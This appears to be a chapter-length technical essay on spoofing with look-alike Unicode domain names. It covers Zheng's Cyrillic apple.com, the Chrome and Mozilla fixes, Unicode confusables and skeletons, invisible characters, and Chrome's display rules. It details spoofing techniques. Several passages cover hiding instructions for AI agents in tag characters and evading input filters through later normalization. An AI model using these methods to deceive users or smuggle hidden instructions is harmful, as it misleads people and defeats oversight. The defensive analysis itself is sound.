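Restrictions on characters can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. *Funny Accents* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and Joosen, 2019) examined brands whose proper spelling has an accent or other mark that their domain name lacks. Nestlé, for example, uses nestle.com. The address nestlé.com would be the natural one for the company, but it would also be a better disguise than most for a fraudster, because it looks more correct than the real one.

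To find these names, the researchers visited the home pages of a million popular domains in August and September 2018 and obtained 849,341 page titles. A program compared each title with the domain name and, if the two matched except for accents, added the accents to the domain name. This produced 15,276 plausible names, which the researchers checked against the registries' character rules, the DNS and the registrar GoDaddy.

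| Status of the accented name | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open to anyone | 6,608 | 43% |
| Unavailable or subject to other conditions | 4,116 | 27% |
| Barred by the registry's character rules | 1,363 | 9% |
| Already registered | 3,189 | 21% |

Even the brand's owner could not register the 9 per cent. Few registries accepted the Š in Škoda, for instance, so the carmaker owned relatively few of its accented names. Such a ban also keeps impostors out, but it didn't cover the 43 per cent, which anyone with a GoDaddy account could have bought.

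Of the names already registered, half clearly belonged to the owner of the original domain and another 9 per cent probably did. About 35 per cent belonged to someone else, in most cases a speculator who had parked the name or put it up for sale. Le Pochat and colleagues found no confirmed phishing, but they relied mainly on blacklists, and they cite other work in which such lists missed more than 90 per cent of phishing sites on imitative domains. They did find some dubious sites, including pokémongo.com, which offered a "cheat code" through a survey scam.

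The German ß caused problems even when nobody was attempting fraud. The older IDN standard converts it to ss, while IDNA2008 keeps it as a separate letter, and in 2018 browsers followed different standards. The same link to preußische-allgemeine.de opened one site in Chrome and a different one in Firefox. Apple's mail program on the iPhone displayed messages from a ß domain as if they came from the ss domain, until the researchers prompted Apple to fix it. A registry could have removed the danger by requiring both spellings to have the same owner, but the .de registry did not.

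The researchers hoped that ICANN's guidelines would help. Version 4.0, then the latest, told registries to block variants or keep them with one owner, and some registries already did this for accented letters. The Board held back those guidelines, along with others. Under version 4.1, registries are only "encouraged to consider" a policy on look-alikes within the Latin script, so a registry can still sell an accented version of a brand name to someone other than the brand's owner.

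## The all-Cyrillic apple.com of 2017

### Five letters from one script

By January 2017 the researcher Xudong Zheng had bought a .com address that Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed as apple.com. Its Punycode form is xn--80ak6aa92e.com. The address was a whole-script confusable, a name in one script that looks like a name in another. Mozilla had known since 2012 that its display rules let such names through.

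*Phishing with Unicode Domains* (Zheng, 2017) describes two imitations of apple.com. In the first, only the a is Cyrillic, so the label mixes two scripts and the browsers show it as xn--pple-43d. In the second, which Zheng bought, every letter is Cyrillic. Russian has letters that look like a, p and e, and the palochka (U+04CF), used in several languages of the Caucasus, looks like an l. The browsers checked only whether the letters all came from one script, not what they looked like, so they displayed this name in Unicode.

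Mozilla's public record of Zheng's report is titled *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*. The fake address looked identical to the real one on those two systems, but the font differed slightly on Apple's computers. For a time the fake site relayed requests to a genuine one, much like the fake bank in the 2001 paper, so visitors could not tell from the page itself that the site was fake.

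Zheng advised people to use a password manager, which ignores the shape of the letters. An AI agent that is allowed to open only apple.com has the same protection if ordinary software checks the address before the agent connects.

Zheng reported the problem to Google and Mozilla on 20 January 2017. Google added a fix to the development version of Chrome on 24 March, and Zheng published his account on 14 April. Google released the fix in Chrome 58 on 19 April, 89 days after the report. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2017) credits Zheng with reporting a medium-severity address-bar spoof, for which Google paid him $2,000. He learned only after publishing that Opera had the same problem.

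### Chrome's 22 letters

Jungshik Shin, the Google engineer who wrote the fix, explained his choices in Chromium's *Block domain labels made of Cyrillic letters that look alike Latin*. (Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome.) The new check works on one label at a time:

1. If the top-level domain is itself an IDN, such as .рф, Chrome skips the check.
2. Otherwise it picks out the Cyrillic letters in the label. It ignores hyphens and other characters that are not letters, because a reviewer pointed out that a hyphen would otherwise be enough to defeat the check.
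3. If all of those letters belong to a short list of Latin look-alikes, Chrome displays the label in Punycode.
4. If even one falls outside the list, the label goes through the ordinary rules.

Most real Russian words pass the check because they contain at least one letter that no English reader would take for a Latin one. The hard part was deciding which letters to list. Nobody doubted а, е and о, but м, т, н and в look like small Latin capitals, and Shin thought it debatable whether to include them. He tried his first list on about 865,000 names under .рф. Chrome would have displayed 10,486 of them (1.2 per cent) in Punycode if the list included the small capitals, and 800 if it didn't. He then limited the check to names under ASCII top-level domains, which he thought would allow a longer list.

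The longest list of letters Shin tried affected about 2,800 of the 1,042,537 IDNs under .com, or 0.27 per cent. He gave Mozilla this figure, and its developers kept using it to estimate how many names Chrome's approach would affect. But Shin did not keep that list. The 22-letter list that Chromium later linked to in its description of the rule leaves out the small capitals, and Shin counted only 500 to 600 names affected by the shorter lists, or about 0.05 per cent. Mozilla's estimate was therefore roughly five times too high.

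Neither number separates honest names from imitations. Dveditz, the Mozilla security reviewer, asked how many of the 2,800 were legitimate and how many were demonstrations like Zheng's. He was more worried about .ru and .ua, where Russian and Ukrainian words made up entirely of the listed letters might be common. Chrome's rule covered those domains at first, but Google now exempts them and a few others that host many Cyrillic names.

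Shin called the fix an ad hoc measure and was already planning to compare names with those of popular sites. Checking a label against the list of letters can show that it might pass for a Latin word, but not whether anyone owns that word as a domain. The check also misses an imitation with one letter outside the list, even if few readers would notice that letter.

### Why Mozilla refused

Mozilla developer Valentin Gosu first wrote a patch that was narrower than Chrome's fix and banned only the palochka. Simon Montagu objected that a legitimate Cyrillic name might need the letter, and that the ban would not stop an all-Cyrillic ace.com. Gerv, who had run Mozilla's approved list, agreed and closed the report as "won't fix". He wrote that Firefox did not try to prevent whole-script look-alikes because a program could not detect them. Others reopened the report when Shin described what Chrome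 was doing.

Gerv's main objection to copying Chrome was that its rule restricts Cyrillic for the benefit of Latin. Russian speakers lose the .com names that happen to resemble Latin words, while English speakers can still use any Latin word. He asked Mozilla's critics to imagine that Russians had invented the internet and Latin letters had come later, and asked whether they would accept that a Latin name could not work properly in browsers because it resembled a Cyrillic one. Dveditz considered a matching restriction on Latin look-alikes under Cyrillic top-level domains, but thought it would be "only legalistically fair" because .com was so much more important.

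Mozilla also wanted a name to display the same way in every copy of Firefox, so that site owners knew what their visitors would see. This is a good argument against rules that depend on the user's language but, as dveditz pointed out, not against Chrome's rule, which gives the same result on every computer.

Some registries already blocked look-alike names or bundled them under one owner, and Gerv saw no reason why their customers should suffer for the .com registry's failure to do either. The .eu registry, for example, had bundled look-alikes since 2015. Dveditz noted that .eu accepted Cyrillic names because Bulgaria is in the European Union, and Chrome's rule would have displayed some of them as Punycode.

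Jonathan Kingston, another Mozilla developer, added that a registry can compare each new name with every existing one before selling it, but a browser cannot do this before displaying a page. Gerv wrote that companies would "sadly" have to find and buy the look-alikes of their own names until the .com registry acted.

He also doubted that the attack mattered much. He had never seen anyone lose something of value to a whole-script look-alike, and he expected he never would, because phishers made enough money without the trick. An important domain had at most one perfect Cyrillic double, and usually none. Later counts mostly support him. Liu and colleagues found only one real attack among the look-alikes registered by that autumn. Such counts are weaker evidence about attacks on a few chosen people, which may never reach a blacklist.

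### The replies

Zheng's article drew many new people into the discussion, some of them angry. Gerv told them they were complaining to Mozilla instead of the registries because Mozilla worked in the open, so "we are easier to shout at".

One participant could not see why Firefox should trust the people who sold domain names, who had "clearly not shown competency thus far". Ajedi32, the most persistent critic, pointed to how Mozilla had treated WoSign, a company that issued website certificates. When WoSign broke the rules, Firefox stopped trusting its new certificates rather than leaving users exposed on the ground that WoSign was to blame. Mozilla could not penalize a careless registry in a similar way, because it had given up its approved list.

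Even a careful registry can't control subdomains, so Dveditz saw an advantage in Chrome's fix, which checks every label in a name. Another participant described an attack that would work even if the registry had refused to sell the look-alike. The operator of a malicious public Wi-Fi network can send people to an unregistered name and serve a fake page there. If the operator impersonates the real site instead, the browser may refuse the connection because it has a stored record that the site requires encryption. It has no such record for a look-alike the user has never visited.

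Gerv and others thought that Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning people about known dangerous sites, should deal with actual phishing. Another developer, Gijs, argued that only a site's content could show whether it was malicious, since an honest business might use the same letters. Shin agreed that Safe Browsing had far more information than a browser, and said he had tried and failed to persuade the people running it to do more about look-alike names. But an attacker could register a name and use it against one person within a few hours, before the service had a record of it.

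Ajedi32 complained more broadly that Mozilla rejected every remedy that did not protect everybody. He thought a measure that helped many users was worth having even if it missed some. This answers the objections about gaps in coverage, but not the one about fairness, because partial protection burdens people with Cyrillic names and mostly benefits people who read Latin script.

Marco Bonardo, also at Mozilla, observed, however, that the affected names already looked broken in the browser with the largest market share. Their owners would therefore gain little if Firefox didn't follow Chrome. There were also only 500 to 600 such names under .com, so the practical case for following Chrome was stronger than Mozilla's developers realised, whatever one thinks of the principle.

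### Display by language and by script

Microsoft's browsers took the user's languages into account. Internet Explorer displayed an IDN in Unicode only if its characters belonged to one of the computer's system languages. Zheng found that the fake apple.com also worked in Internet Explorer if the user had enabled Russian, and Microsoft acknowledged in its documentation that adding languages increased the risk of spoofing. According to participants in the Mozilla discussion, the newer Edge asked users whether to allow a set of characters the first time they encountered a domain that used it.

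This would appeal to someone who reads no Cyrillic. Ajedi32 said that a Russian domain name meant nothing to him in either form, so displaying it in Unicode exposed him to fakes without benefiting him. Gerv answered that a computer's language is a poor guide to what its user can read. Many people who use the American version of Windows read Russian, and several people may share one machine. A business with a Cyrillic name could not tell which customers would see what looked like gibberish instead of its name.

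Shin raised the more basic problem that the rule does not protect Russian, Bulgarian or Ukrainian readers, who still cannot tell the two addresses apart. Characters within one language can also look alike. A contributor to the discussion gave the Japanese example of 口 ("mouth") and ロ (the syllable "ro"), which are hard to distinguish in most Japanese fonts.

Chrome had once worked in a similar way, using the list of languages in the browser's settings, but Google dropped this rule in version 51. Before then, someone with only English on that list would presumably have seen Zheng's address in Punycode. The change made Chrome's display of addresses more consistent for speakers of other languages but exposed English speakers to the trick.

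Language-based display has no close equivalent for an AI agent. Such a rule depends on the reader knowing only a few scripts, but a language model can usually read many, whatever language its user speaks.

Safari displayed the fake name in Punycode from the start. According to Punycoder, a site that converts domain names, Safari checks for allowed scripts and look-alike characters, with exceptions for particular top-level domains. Such a check protects everybody equally, including people who read several scripts. However, a legitimate name in a script outside the allowed set appears in Punycode even if it resembles nothing else. The list of look-alikes also needs updating. In February 2026, *Punycode encode U+0138 in the host of a displayed URL* (Christensen, 2026) added a letter that looks like a small k.

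By April 2017, the same address could look different in each major browser. Vittorio Bertola, an engineer at the software company Open-Xchange, complained about this on an ICANN mailing list, and Stojicevic (2017) replied in *And now about phishing*. Bertola feared that people would come to see IDNs as a phishing tool and turn them off altogether. Many news sites were already recommending a hidden Firefox setting that displays every IDN in Punycode, which Zheng had suggested as a temporary remedy. Asmus Freytag objected in the same exchange that readers can seldom work out which domain the Punycode stands for, so the advice suited only people who never visited sites with IDNs.

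The draft of ICANN's guidelines then open for comment said that registries "may" reserve whole-script look-alikes for the owner of the original name. Bertola argued for "must", but version 4.1 did not include that change.

A year later, Krebs on Security (2018), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported a test by Alex Holden, the founder of Hold Security, which Krebs advises without pay. Holden registered an all-Cyrillic version of ca.com, the address of a software company, and obtained a valid certificate for it. Firefox was the only major browser that displayed the name as ca.com, with a green padlock. Chrome, Safari, Internet Explorer and Edge displayed it in Punycode. Several readers found that Firefox did show the Punycode when they held the pointer over the link. Mozilla told Krebs that its rule on mixing scripts had solved almost all spoofing with IDNs, and that registries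 were best placed to deal with the rest. Krebs did not consider the threat very pressing, since simpler phishing worked well enough.

### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla kept to this policy for at least seven years. In August 2024 a user testing Firefox 130 found that the hidden setting no longer worked and that Zheng's domain still appeared as apple.com. In Mozilla's discussion of the problem, *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working*, one developer repeated that Mozilla would not break all Cyrillic names under .com to stop a few imitations. Gosu, who had written the rejected patch in 2017, said there that a fix for the fake apple.com was coming. Mozilla also restored the setting.

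Firefox's fix is much like Chrome's. Debian's *nsIDNService.cpp*, a copy of source code from Firefox 147, lists 28 Cyrillic letters. Firefox checks whether every Cyrillic letter in a label is on the list and, if so, displays the label in Punycode. The check does not apply under top-level domains in Cyrillic, or under eight others, including .ru, .ua, .bg and .kz. It is on by default in Debian's *StaticPrefList.yaml*, from Firefox 148. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) date that version to 24 February 2026.

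The table shows how each browser's rule on whole-script confusables treats a label made only of listed Cyrillic letters. Other rules can still make the browser display such a label in Punycode.

| Browser | Under .com | Under .ru | Under .рф |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 2017 | Unicode | Unicode | Unicode |
| Chrome 58, 2017 | Punycode | Punycode | Unicode |
| Chrome, 2026 | Punycode | Unicode | Unicode |
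| Firefox 148, 2026 | Punycode | Unicode | Unicode |

Zheng's and Holden's domain names both consist of listed letters, so Firefox 148 displays them in Punycode unless the user turns the check off. But the original report was still open in September 2025, with a low severity rating and no developer assigned, so anyone who read only that page could conclude that Mozilla had never changed its mind.

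Firefox's list contains all 22 letters on Chrome's 2017 list, plus six more. Four of the six (к, м, ы and ю) are common in Russian, and ы and ю do not look much like any single Latin letter. A longer list catches more imitations but also more ordinary words, so the Cyrillic .com names that Gerv wanted to protect may now fare worse in Firefox than under the rule he refused to copy.

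## Unicode's normalization and look-alike tables

Engineers at Google and Mozilla picked a few dozen Cyrillic letters by hand. The Unicode Consortium maintains a far larger table, confusables.txt, which lists look-alikes for thousands of characters in many scripts. The Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also called Unicode Technical Standard 39, gives the rules for using the table. The current version, 18, is dated 27 August 2026.

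Programs that check names often combine this table with normalization and the removal of invisible characters. Each of the three misses some characters that the others handle.

### Normalizing, removing and comparing

Compatibility normalization, or NFKC (Normalization Form Compatibility Composition), replaces variant forms of a character with the standard one. For example, it turns the wide Latin letters of East Asian typesetting, the bold letters of mathematics and superscript digits into ordinary letters and digits. It also combines an o and a separate pair of dots into the single code point ö. NFKC replaces one character with another only if Unicode's data records both as forms of the same character, so it leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged even though it looks like the Latin a.

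NFKC leaves joiners and tag characters intact, so removing invisible characters takes a separate step. Unicode's data marks the code points that software should normally not display, including joiners, variation selectors and tag characters. A program can delete these code points and keep the rest of the text, or reject any text that contains them.

A skeleton is a string that software computes only to test whether two names look alike. Version 18 defines the steps:

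1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen. This matters only for text with Hebrew, Arabic or other right-to-left characters, where the stored order can differ from the visible one.
2. Convert the string to NFD, a milder normalization that separates letters from their accents but does not touch wide or bold variants.
3. Remove the invisible characters.
4. Replace each character with its entry in confusables.txt, if it has one. The ligature œ, for example, becomes an o and an e.
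5. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical.

Suppose someone writes "cat" with a wide c, a Cyrillic а, a zero-width non-joiner and an ordinary t. The table shows what each operation does to this string when applied alone.

| Operation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | wide c (U+FF43) | Cyrillic а (U+0430) | non-joiner (U+200C) | t |
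| NFKC | ordinary c | Cyrillic а | non-joiner | t |
| Removal of invisible characters | wide c | Cyrillic а | gone | t |
| Skeleton | ordinary c | Latin a | gone | t |

Only the skeleton matches that of the ordinary word "cat". If a program ran NFKC and then removed the invisible characters, the remaining three letters would look like "cat", but a search for "cat" would still miss them because the а is Cyrillic.

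The Consortium warns against replacing all text with its skeleton, because the table changes ordinary text as well. It turns m into rn, so the skeleton of "map" is "rnap", and the skeleton of the number 10 is a small l followed by a capital O. A skeleton can also mix scripts, so software should not display it. The Consortium likens it to a hash code, a value that is useful only for comparison. A program that stores skeletons in a database must recompute them at every Unicode update, because entries in the table can change.

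The comparison also produces false alarms. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the table lists all three as alike, even if nobody would confuse the first with the third. Turkish dotless ı, for example, counts as a look-alike of i because the two look the same once they carry an accent. Scoring how similar two characters look would be more accurate, but the Consortium decided it would need much more computation and better data.

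### How many scripts a name may mix

Unicode Technical Standard 39 also defines six restriction levels for identifiers, such as domain names, user names and the names of program variables. Each level allows everything the previous one does.

| Level | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | Basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation |
| 2. Single Script | Any one script; the scripts of Japanese count as one |
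| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin together with the scripts of Japanese, Chinese or Korean |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin together with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture, such as Toys-Я-Us |
| 6. Unrestricted | Characters outside the application's approved set as well |

To find the level, software looks up which scripts use each character. A string counts as single-script if all its characters have at least one script in common. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script, so "Circ1e" with a digit 1 in place of the l counts as single-script. It even meets level 1, because all its characters are ASCII. (A separate test catches digits from different numbering systems, such as the Bengali four, which resembles an 8.)

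Bold and sans-serif mathematical letters also belong to every script, so "Circle" written in them would pass as single-script. An application can exclude these letters through its approved set, as the Consortium recommends.

Mozilla chose the Moderately Restrictive level for Firefox in 2012. Of the stricter levels, only ASCII-Only would have blocked Zheng's look-alike apple.com, because a name written wholly in Cyrillic meets level 2, the next strictest. ASCII-Only would also have blocked every other IDN.

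The standard has a separate test for whole-script confusables, but the table links so many Latin and Cyrillic letters that this test flags many legitimate words. The Consortium therefore suggests considering the rest of the address. A browser might accept "circle" under .com and its Cyrillic look-alike under .рф, but warn the user if either appeared under the other's top-level domain. Chrome and Firefox follow half of this suggestion, checking Cyrillic names under .com but not Latin names under .рф.

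### Invisible characters in domain names

The domain-name standards have dealt with invisible characters in three ways.

| Characters | Standard of 2003 | IDNA2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, variation selectors | Dropped | Banned |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Dropped | Allowed in certain contexts |
| Direction controls, tag characters | Banned | Banned |

Dropping a character prevents anyone from registering the name with it and the name without it separately, because both lead to the same site. But the user gets no sign that the software has changed the name. As Freytag explained in a 2018 draft, IDNA2008 instead excludes every character by default and admits only those whose Unicode properties suit them to domain names. Most invisible characters don't have those properties, so they remain excluded.

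The joiners were an exception because some languages need them. The Consortium gives three examples:

- In Persian, one sequence of six letters means "names of". With a non-joiner before the fifth letter, which stops it from connecting to the fourth, the word means "a letter". Under the 2003 standard, both words led to the same domain.
- The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" needs a non-joiner to keep two consonants apart, and is misspelled without it.
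- In Sinhala, the name of Sri Lanka contains a joiner that fuses the first consonants. Readers can still make out the name if the space is missing, but the Consortium calls the result of removing the joiner unacceptable.

IDNA2008 therefore accepts a joiner only where it could make a visible difference. The non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian word. Either character may also follow a virama, the sign in Indic scripts that removes a consonant's built-in vowel and often fuses it with the next consonant. The standard forbids a joiner between two Latin letters because it would do nothing.

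The change took a long time to reach all software. The Consortium's compatibility rules included a transitional mode that let programs keep dropping the joiners, so the same link could lead to different sites in different browsers, as it did with the German ß. According to Scherer (2024), the Consortium deprecated this mode in Unicode 15.1.

Unicode Technical Standard 39 is now stricter about joiners than IDNA2008. Until version 15, its recommended characters for identifiers included both joiners. Since then, an application that accepts them has had to declare the exception and limit them to specified contexts. Version 18 narrowed one of these contexts. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), the previous version, allowed a vowel sign or similar mark between the non-joiner and the letter after it, but version 18 does not. Version 18 also requires a consonant cluster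 around a virama, whereas IDNA2008 requires only the virama. Any name that meets the new conditions therefore also satisfies IDNA2008's rules.

These conditions still allow some joiners that have no visible effect. Tamil needs a joiner in only one sequence, so most of the Tamil sequences the conditions allow look the same with or without it. The Consortium suggests that software for Tamil allow only that one sequence.

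Mozilla's list of characters that Firefox never displays is blunter. It covers invisible characters in any context, along with look-alikes of the slash and the dot. Mozilla's notes on the 2012 rules leave open whether IDNA2008 had already banned everything on the list or whether the list also blocked characters that IDNA2008 permits. The joiners are the obvious candidates for the second case, because they are invisible and IDNA2008 newly permitted them.

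None of these rules covers the text of a web page or an e-mail, where a tag character may be part of a flag emoji. In early 2026 the Unicode Consortium was considering a proposal for detecting misplaced invisible characters more generally. One of its tests would flag any invisible character that appears twice in a row. In *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026), David Corbett objected that Duployan, a shorthand script, legitimately repeats an invisible control to show that several letters overlap a single letter. He suggested that Unicode treat these controls like those for Egyptian hieroglyphs, which it does not class as ignorable.

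### Thirty-one disagreements

NFKC and the look-alike table sometimes map the same character differently. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by Paul Wood, a developer writing as paultendo, compares the two using Unicode 16 data, in which the table had about 6,565 entries.

| Characters | Number | NFKC gives | The table gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ), used in old printing | 1 | s | f |
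| Styled forms of capital I, including the Roman numeral one | 16 | I | l |
| Styled forms of zero | 7 | 0 | O |
| Styled forms of one | 7 | 1 | l |

Both sources are correct. The long s is a form of s, so NFKC converts it to s, but it looks more like an f, so the table lists it as a look-alike for f.

The disagreement matters less than the number suggests. The table also has entries for the ordinary I, 0 and 1. If a program applies NFKC and then computes a full skeleton, a bold I becomes an ordinary I and then an l, which is where it would have ended up without NFKC. The same goes for the zeros and ones, so only the long s gives a different skeleton. (If the program also converts capitals to lowercase between the two steps, it gets an i instead of an l, and the 16 forms of I differ too.)

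Wood's example is a new user who asks for the name "ſteve" on a site that already has a "steve":

- If the site applies NFKC first, the new name becomes "steve", and the site finds the conflict.
- If it computes a skeleton without NFKC, the result is "fteve", which does not match the existing user.
- If it refuses every name that contains a listed look-alike, it refuses this one, because ſ resembles f.

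Wood concludes that the site flags the name every time. That is true of a site that refuses listed characters, but one that only compares skeletons would find no conflict. This does little harm if the site keeps the ſ, since other users would probably read the name as "fteve". But if the site applies NFKC after the check, "ſteve" passes and is then stored as "steve", which belongs to someone else. The site should therefore normalize the name first, check the result, and use exactly the string that passed. A filter for an AI agent's input has the same weakness if other software converts the text after the filter runs.

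At first Wood thought the 31 entries were wrong for any program that did not apply NFKC. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, he withdrew this claim after looking at about a dozen systems, none of which used NFKC in the look-alike test. Chromium follows the standard and uses NFD. The Rust programming language's developers avoided NFKC because mathematicians may want to use π and its variant form as two separate names. The Python library behind a popular sign-up tool for websites looks up characters without normalizing them. Ergo, a chat server, computes the skeleton before converting capitals to lowercase, because the reverse order would lose information about shape. Its developers also removed the entry that turns m into rn, to reduce false alarms.

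Wood reported his findings to the Consortium in February 2026. He asked only for a note that programmers who apply NFKC first should filter the table accordingly, not for any change to the entries. Version 18's section on look-alikes contains no such note.

### An unfinished table

The look-alike table has changed more than the standard's text. In version 16, the Consortium updated the definitions of skeleton and confusable, and in version 17 it added a discussion of the domain-name rules developed by ICANN and the internet's standards body. For version 18, the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) lists only a clarified term and the removal of outdated text in its summary, which omits the narrower rule for the non-joiner. But the Unicode Consortium (2026) also announced "significant revisions" to the look-alike data.

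According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, these included corrections and additions from a large backlog of public suggestions, only part of which made it into the new version. The Consortium also deleted many lines for characters that NFD always breaks up, because software that computes a skeleton applies NFD before it consults the table and so never looks those characters up. A program that looks up raw characters, like the Python library in Wood's survey, could have used those lines and will lose them when it updates.

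The Consortium describes the collection of look-alikes as ongoing. Volunteers and companies contributed lists, and programs searched fonts for characters with identical shapes. The scripts of South and Southeast Asia still need special attention, and scripts in limited use have not been a priority. The table also cannot record some resemblances, because each entry starts from a single character. In Tamil, for example, two sequences of four characters can produce the same image of the word "shri".

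Outsiders have found other gaps. *Response to PRI 451*, from 2022, compared the table with ICANN's rules for domain names, for which panels of local experts had decided which characters were too similar to coexist, and listed pairs missing from the Consortium's data. In autumn 2026, after the release of version 18, the Unicode Consortium approved adding more Chinese look-alikes, such as 言 and 訁.

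In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, Wood used a computer to search for look-alikes missing from the table. He started with 23,317 letters and numerals that the table did not list, excluding Chinese characters and Korean syllables. His computer had fonts for 12,555 of them. He compared the shapes of these characters with the Latin letters and digits and found 793 matches from 96 scripts.

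The total of 793 is too high because the program scaled the images to the same size before comparing them. In *When shape similarity lies*, Wood reported that 154 of the 793 were more than twice or less than half as wide or tall as their supposed double, so a reader would notice the difference. Some of the remaining 639 may be in rare scripts that a careful registry or website would refuse anyway, but Wood could not test nearly 11,000 other characters because he had no font for them.

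Whether two characters look alike also depends on the font. The Consortium judged likely pairs mainly in the fonts that major operating systems use for menus and address bars, and discarded those that were always distinct at ordinary sizes. Whisper, a security company, drew pairs from the Consortium's table with three text-rendering systems, including Apple's and Microsoft's. It found 2,402 pairs that were confusable in at least one system, but only 400 of them, about one in six, were confusable in all three. Software that relies on a single table will therefore warn some users about differences they can plainly see. An AI model that reads text as tokens doesn't use a font, and the table doesn't show which characters the model will treat as the same.

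The standard also covers only identifiers, and the Consortium notes that keeping a character out of identifiers does not affect its use in ordinary text. The standard's optional rules for e-mail addresses cover the address and the sender's name, but not the message. The part before the @ may not contain joiners, direction controls or other invisible formatting. The rules are looser for the sender's name, which appears in quotation marks before the address. It may mix scripts and include emojis, and the only invisible characters the rules exclude from it are most of the direction controls.

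Skeletons would be of little use for detecting hidden instructions, because they work only when there is another text to compare. A browser can compare a domain name with those of popular sites, as Chrome does, and a website can compare a new user name with existing ones. A hidden instruction in an e-mail does not imitate another text. Computing a skeleton removes invisible characters, so a sentence with a message hidden in tag characters has the same skeleton as the sentence without it. An agent could discover this match only if it already had the clean version.

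## Chrome's rules for displaying domain names, and what gets past them

Chrome combines most of the methods described so far, including lists of permitted characters, limits on mixing scripts, and skeletons. Google publishes the rules as a thirteen-step algorithm. The first twelve steps examine each label on its own, and the last examines the registrable part of the name, which is the label a customer buys plus the top-level domain, as in google.com. Chrome displays a label in Unicode if it passes every step and in Punycode otherwise.

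### Thirteen steps

The table follows two names through the algorithm: öbb.at, an ordinary IDN, and the all-Cyrillic apple.com that Zheng registered.

| Steps | What Chrome tests | öbb.at | All-Cyrillic apple.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Valid characters | ö is valid | All the letters are valid |
| 5–6 | Mixed scripts or numbering systems | Latin only | Cyrillic only |
| 7–8 | Invisible or oddly used characters | None | None |
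| 9–12 | Look-alikes | Passes | Fails step 10, because every letter resembles a Latin one and .com is not exempt |
| 13 | Similarity to popular domains | Chrome looks up obb.at | Not reached |

Chrome therefore displays öbb.at in Unicode, unless obb.at happens to be on its list of popular domains.

In step 1, Chrome converts the label from its xn-- form back to Unicode. (Google's description still specifies the transitional mode for this conversion, which the Unicode Consortium has deprecated.) The conversion fails if the label contains a forbidden character, starts with an accent that has no letter to attach to, or breaks the rules for right-to-left text. Chrome next rejects any character outside the set that the Consortium allows in identifiers, and then any character on Chrome's own blocklist.

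For script mixing, Chrome starts from the Consortium's Highly Restrictive level, one level stricter than the rule Mozilla chose in 2012. A label that mixes Latin and Thai letters can appear in Unicode in Firefox but not in Chrome. Chrome also tightens the level slightly: the only Latin letters it allows with Chinese, Japanese or Korean are the basic letters a to z, so a Japanese label containing an é fails. This restriction was a precaution. According to a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker, a test on almost two million domains under about six top-level domains found no label that it would block.

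Google uses "invisible characters" here to mean marks that a reader cannot see because they repeat. If a letter carries the same accent twice, the second may land exactly on top of the first. Tag characters and the like are not valid in domain names, so they never reach this check.

Step 8 deals with characters that are legitimate in one setting and suspicious in another. Chromium's source code allows the raised dot only between two l's and only on Catalan domains. It also restricts two Icelandic letters, thorn and eth, outside Iceland's .is domain. Chrome accepts the Japanese mark for a long vowel, which looks much like a hyphen, among Japanese characters but not next to a Latin letter. These rules block few names. According to the same comment on Mozilla's tracker, out of roughly a million IDNs under .com, Chrome would block about 25 labels for a Japanese mark or dot next to a character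 the rules don't allow there, and about a dozen more for a character from one Japanese script in a word written in the other.

The four look-alike steps cover different cases. Step 9 checks for confusable characters in the mixtures of scripts that step 5 allows, and step 10 is the whole-script check that Google introduced after Zheng's report. Step 11 catches labels made up only of digits and characters that resemble digits. Step 12 rejects "dangerous patterns", which Google's description does not define. One such pattern may be an extra dot above an i, j or l, which would be very hard or impossible to see. Shin (2017), in *IDN display*, changed Chrome's code to block it. The earlier test for repeated accents had missed the extra dot on an i because Unicode treats i as a single character, not as a dotless letter plus a dot. The change affected just over 80 of a million IDNs under .com.

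### Comparison with popular domains

A domain name with an accented letter can pass all twelve of these steps. In Google's example, googlé.com, the é is a valid Latin letter in an entirely Latin label, and it is common in French. The name is suspicious only because google.com exists, so to catch it, Chrome needs a list of names that attackers are likely to imitate.

According to comments in Chromium's source code, Chrome checks a domain name against popular domains in two ways. It computes the name's skeleton and looks for it in a precomputed list of popular domains' skeletons. It also removes the name's accents and looks for the result in the list of popular domains. If either search finds a match, Chrome displays the name in Punycode.

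The Unicode Consortium's table misses some look-alike characters, so Google's engineers add their own entries. In December 2017 they added a Malayalam letter that resembles an s and the Cyrillic letters that resemble small Latin capitals. Shin had kept those Cyrillic letters off his whole-script list to avoid flagging ordinary words. Including them in the table does much less harm, because Chrome reacts only if the entire name matches a popular one.

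This check does more than any other to protect names in Latin script from imitations in the same script, but it covers only the names on the list. A participant in a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker once put the list at about 5,000 sites. A regional bank may well be missing from it, and a fraudster who wants that bank's customers has no reason to imitate a more famous site instead.

The check also ignores who owns the name. If nestle.com is on the list, nestlé.com will appear in Punycode even if Nestlé has bought it. Chrome doesn't apply the check to plain ASCII names, because the check decides between Unicode and Punycode and an ASCII name has only one form. An imitation that replaces an l with the digit 1 therefore appears as registered.

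### The full-page warning

Chrome's other protection interrupts the visit with a full-page warning that asks whether the user meant a different site. Before showing it, Chrome checks for several reasons to let the visit go ahead:

1. The address does not use HTTP or HTTPS, the two ordinary protocols for web pages.
2. The user is arriving through a redirect that Chrome considers safe.
3. The user already visits the site regularly, which Chrome measures with an engagement score.
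4. The site is on a built-in list of domains.
5. The user has already dismissed the warning for this site in the same tab.

If none of these applies, Chrome compares the site's skeleton with the skeletons of sites the user has recently used and of the top 500 domains. If it finds a match, Chrome blocks the page and shows the warning. It does all of this on the user's own computer.

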